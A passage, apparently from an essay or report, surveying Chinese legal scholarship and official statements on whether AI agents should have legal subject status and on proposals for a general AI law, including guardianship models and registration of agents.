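Chinese law still has no category for AI systems as legal subjects, although scholars continue to propose one. *确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考* ("Rethinking the legal subject status of AI"), a 2024 article, proposes treating AI agents as persons of limited capacity with human guardians, which would put them in roughly the position of a fourteen-year-old buying a phone. The comparison is imperfect because a guardian must act in the child's interests, whereas an AI agent's guardian would presumably act in the interests of its users or the public. *人工智能法律拟制主体地位再探* ("AI as a fictional legal subject, revisited")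 also proposes a human supervisor, and adds rules on the AI's property, liability and termination.

Legislators have not settled the more ordinary questions either. By 2024 scholars had published at least two drafts of a general AI law, but its aims, structure and particular rules remained in dispute, as Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan, Zhou Hui and colleagues (2024) noted in *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("An AI law: necessity and feasibility"). In September 2026 People's Daily Online (2026) listed rights in training data and liability for smart-driving accidents among the legal questions raised by AI, in *为创新护航 为安全划界* ("Protecting innovation, drawing boundaries for safety"). In November Yang Xiangbin of the Ministry of Justice called for progress on AI legislation, as Beijing News (2026) reported in *司法部杨向斌：数字时代下应推进人工智能相关立法* ("AI legislation should advance in the digital age").

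Li Shuguang, the dean of Tianjin University's law school, wants legislators to move faster on a basic law for AI. Chen Bin (2026), in *专家学者探讨如何解决AI时代的法治难题* ("Experts discuss the legal problems of the AI age"), reports that Li also called for better ways to identify AI agents, authorise them, record what they do and control them. This might involve a register of agents, which would resemble the formal step in Peng and Chen's conditions. But a register need not make agents legal persons, since cars are also registered and people or companies still pay for the accidents.
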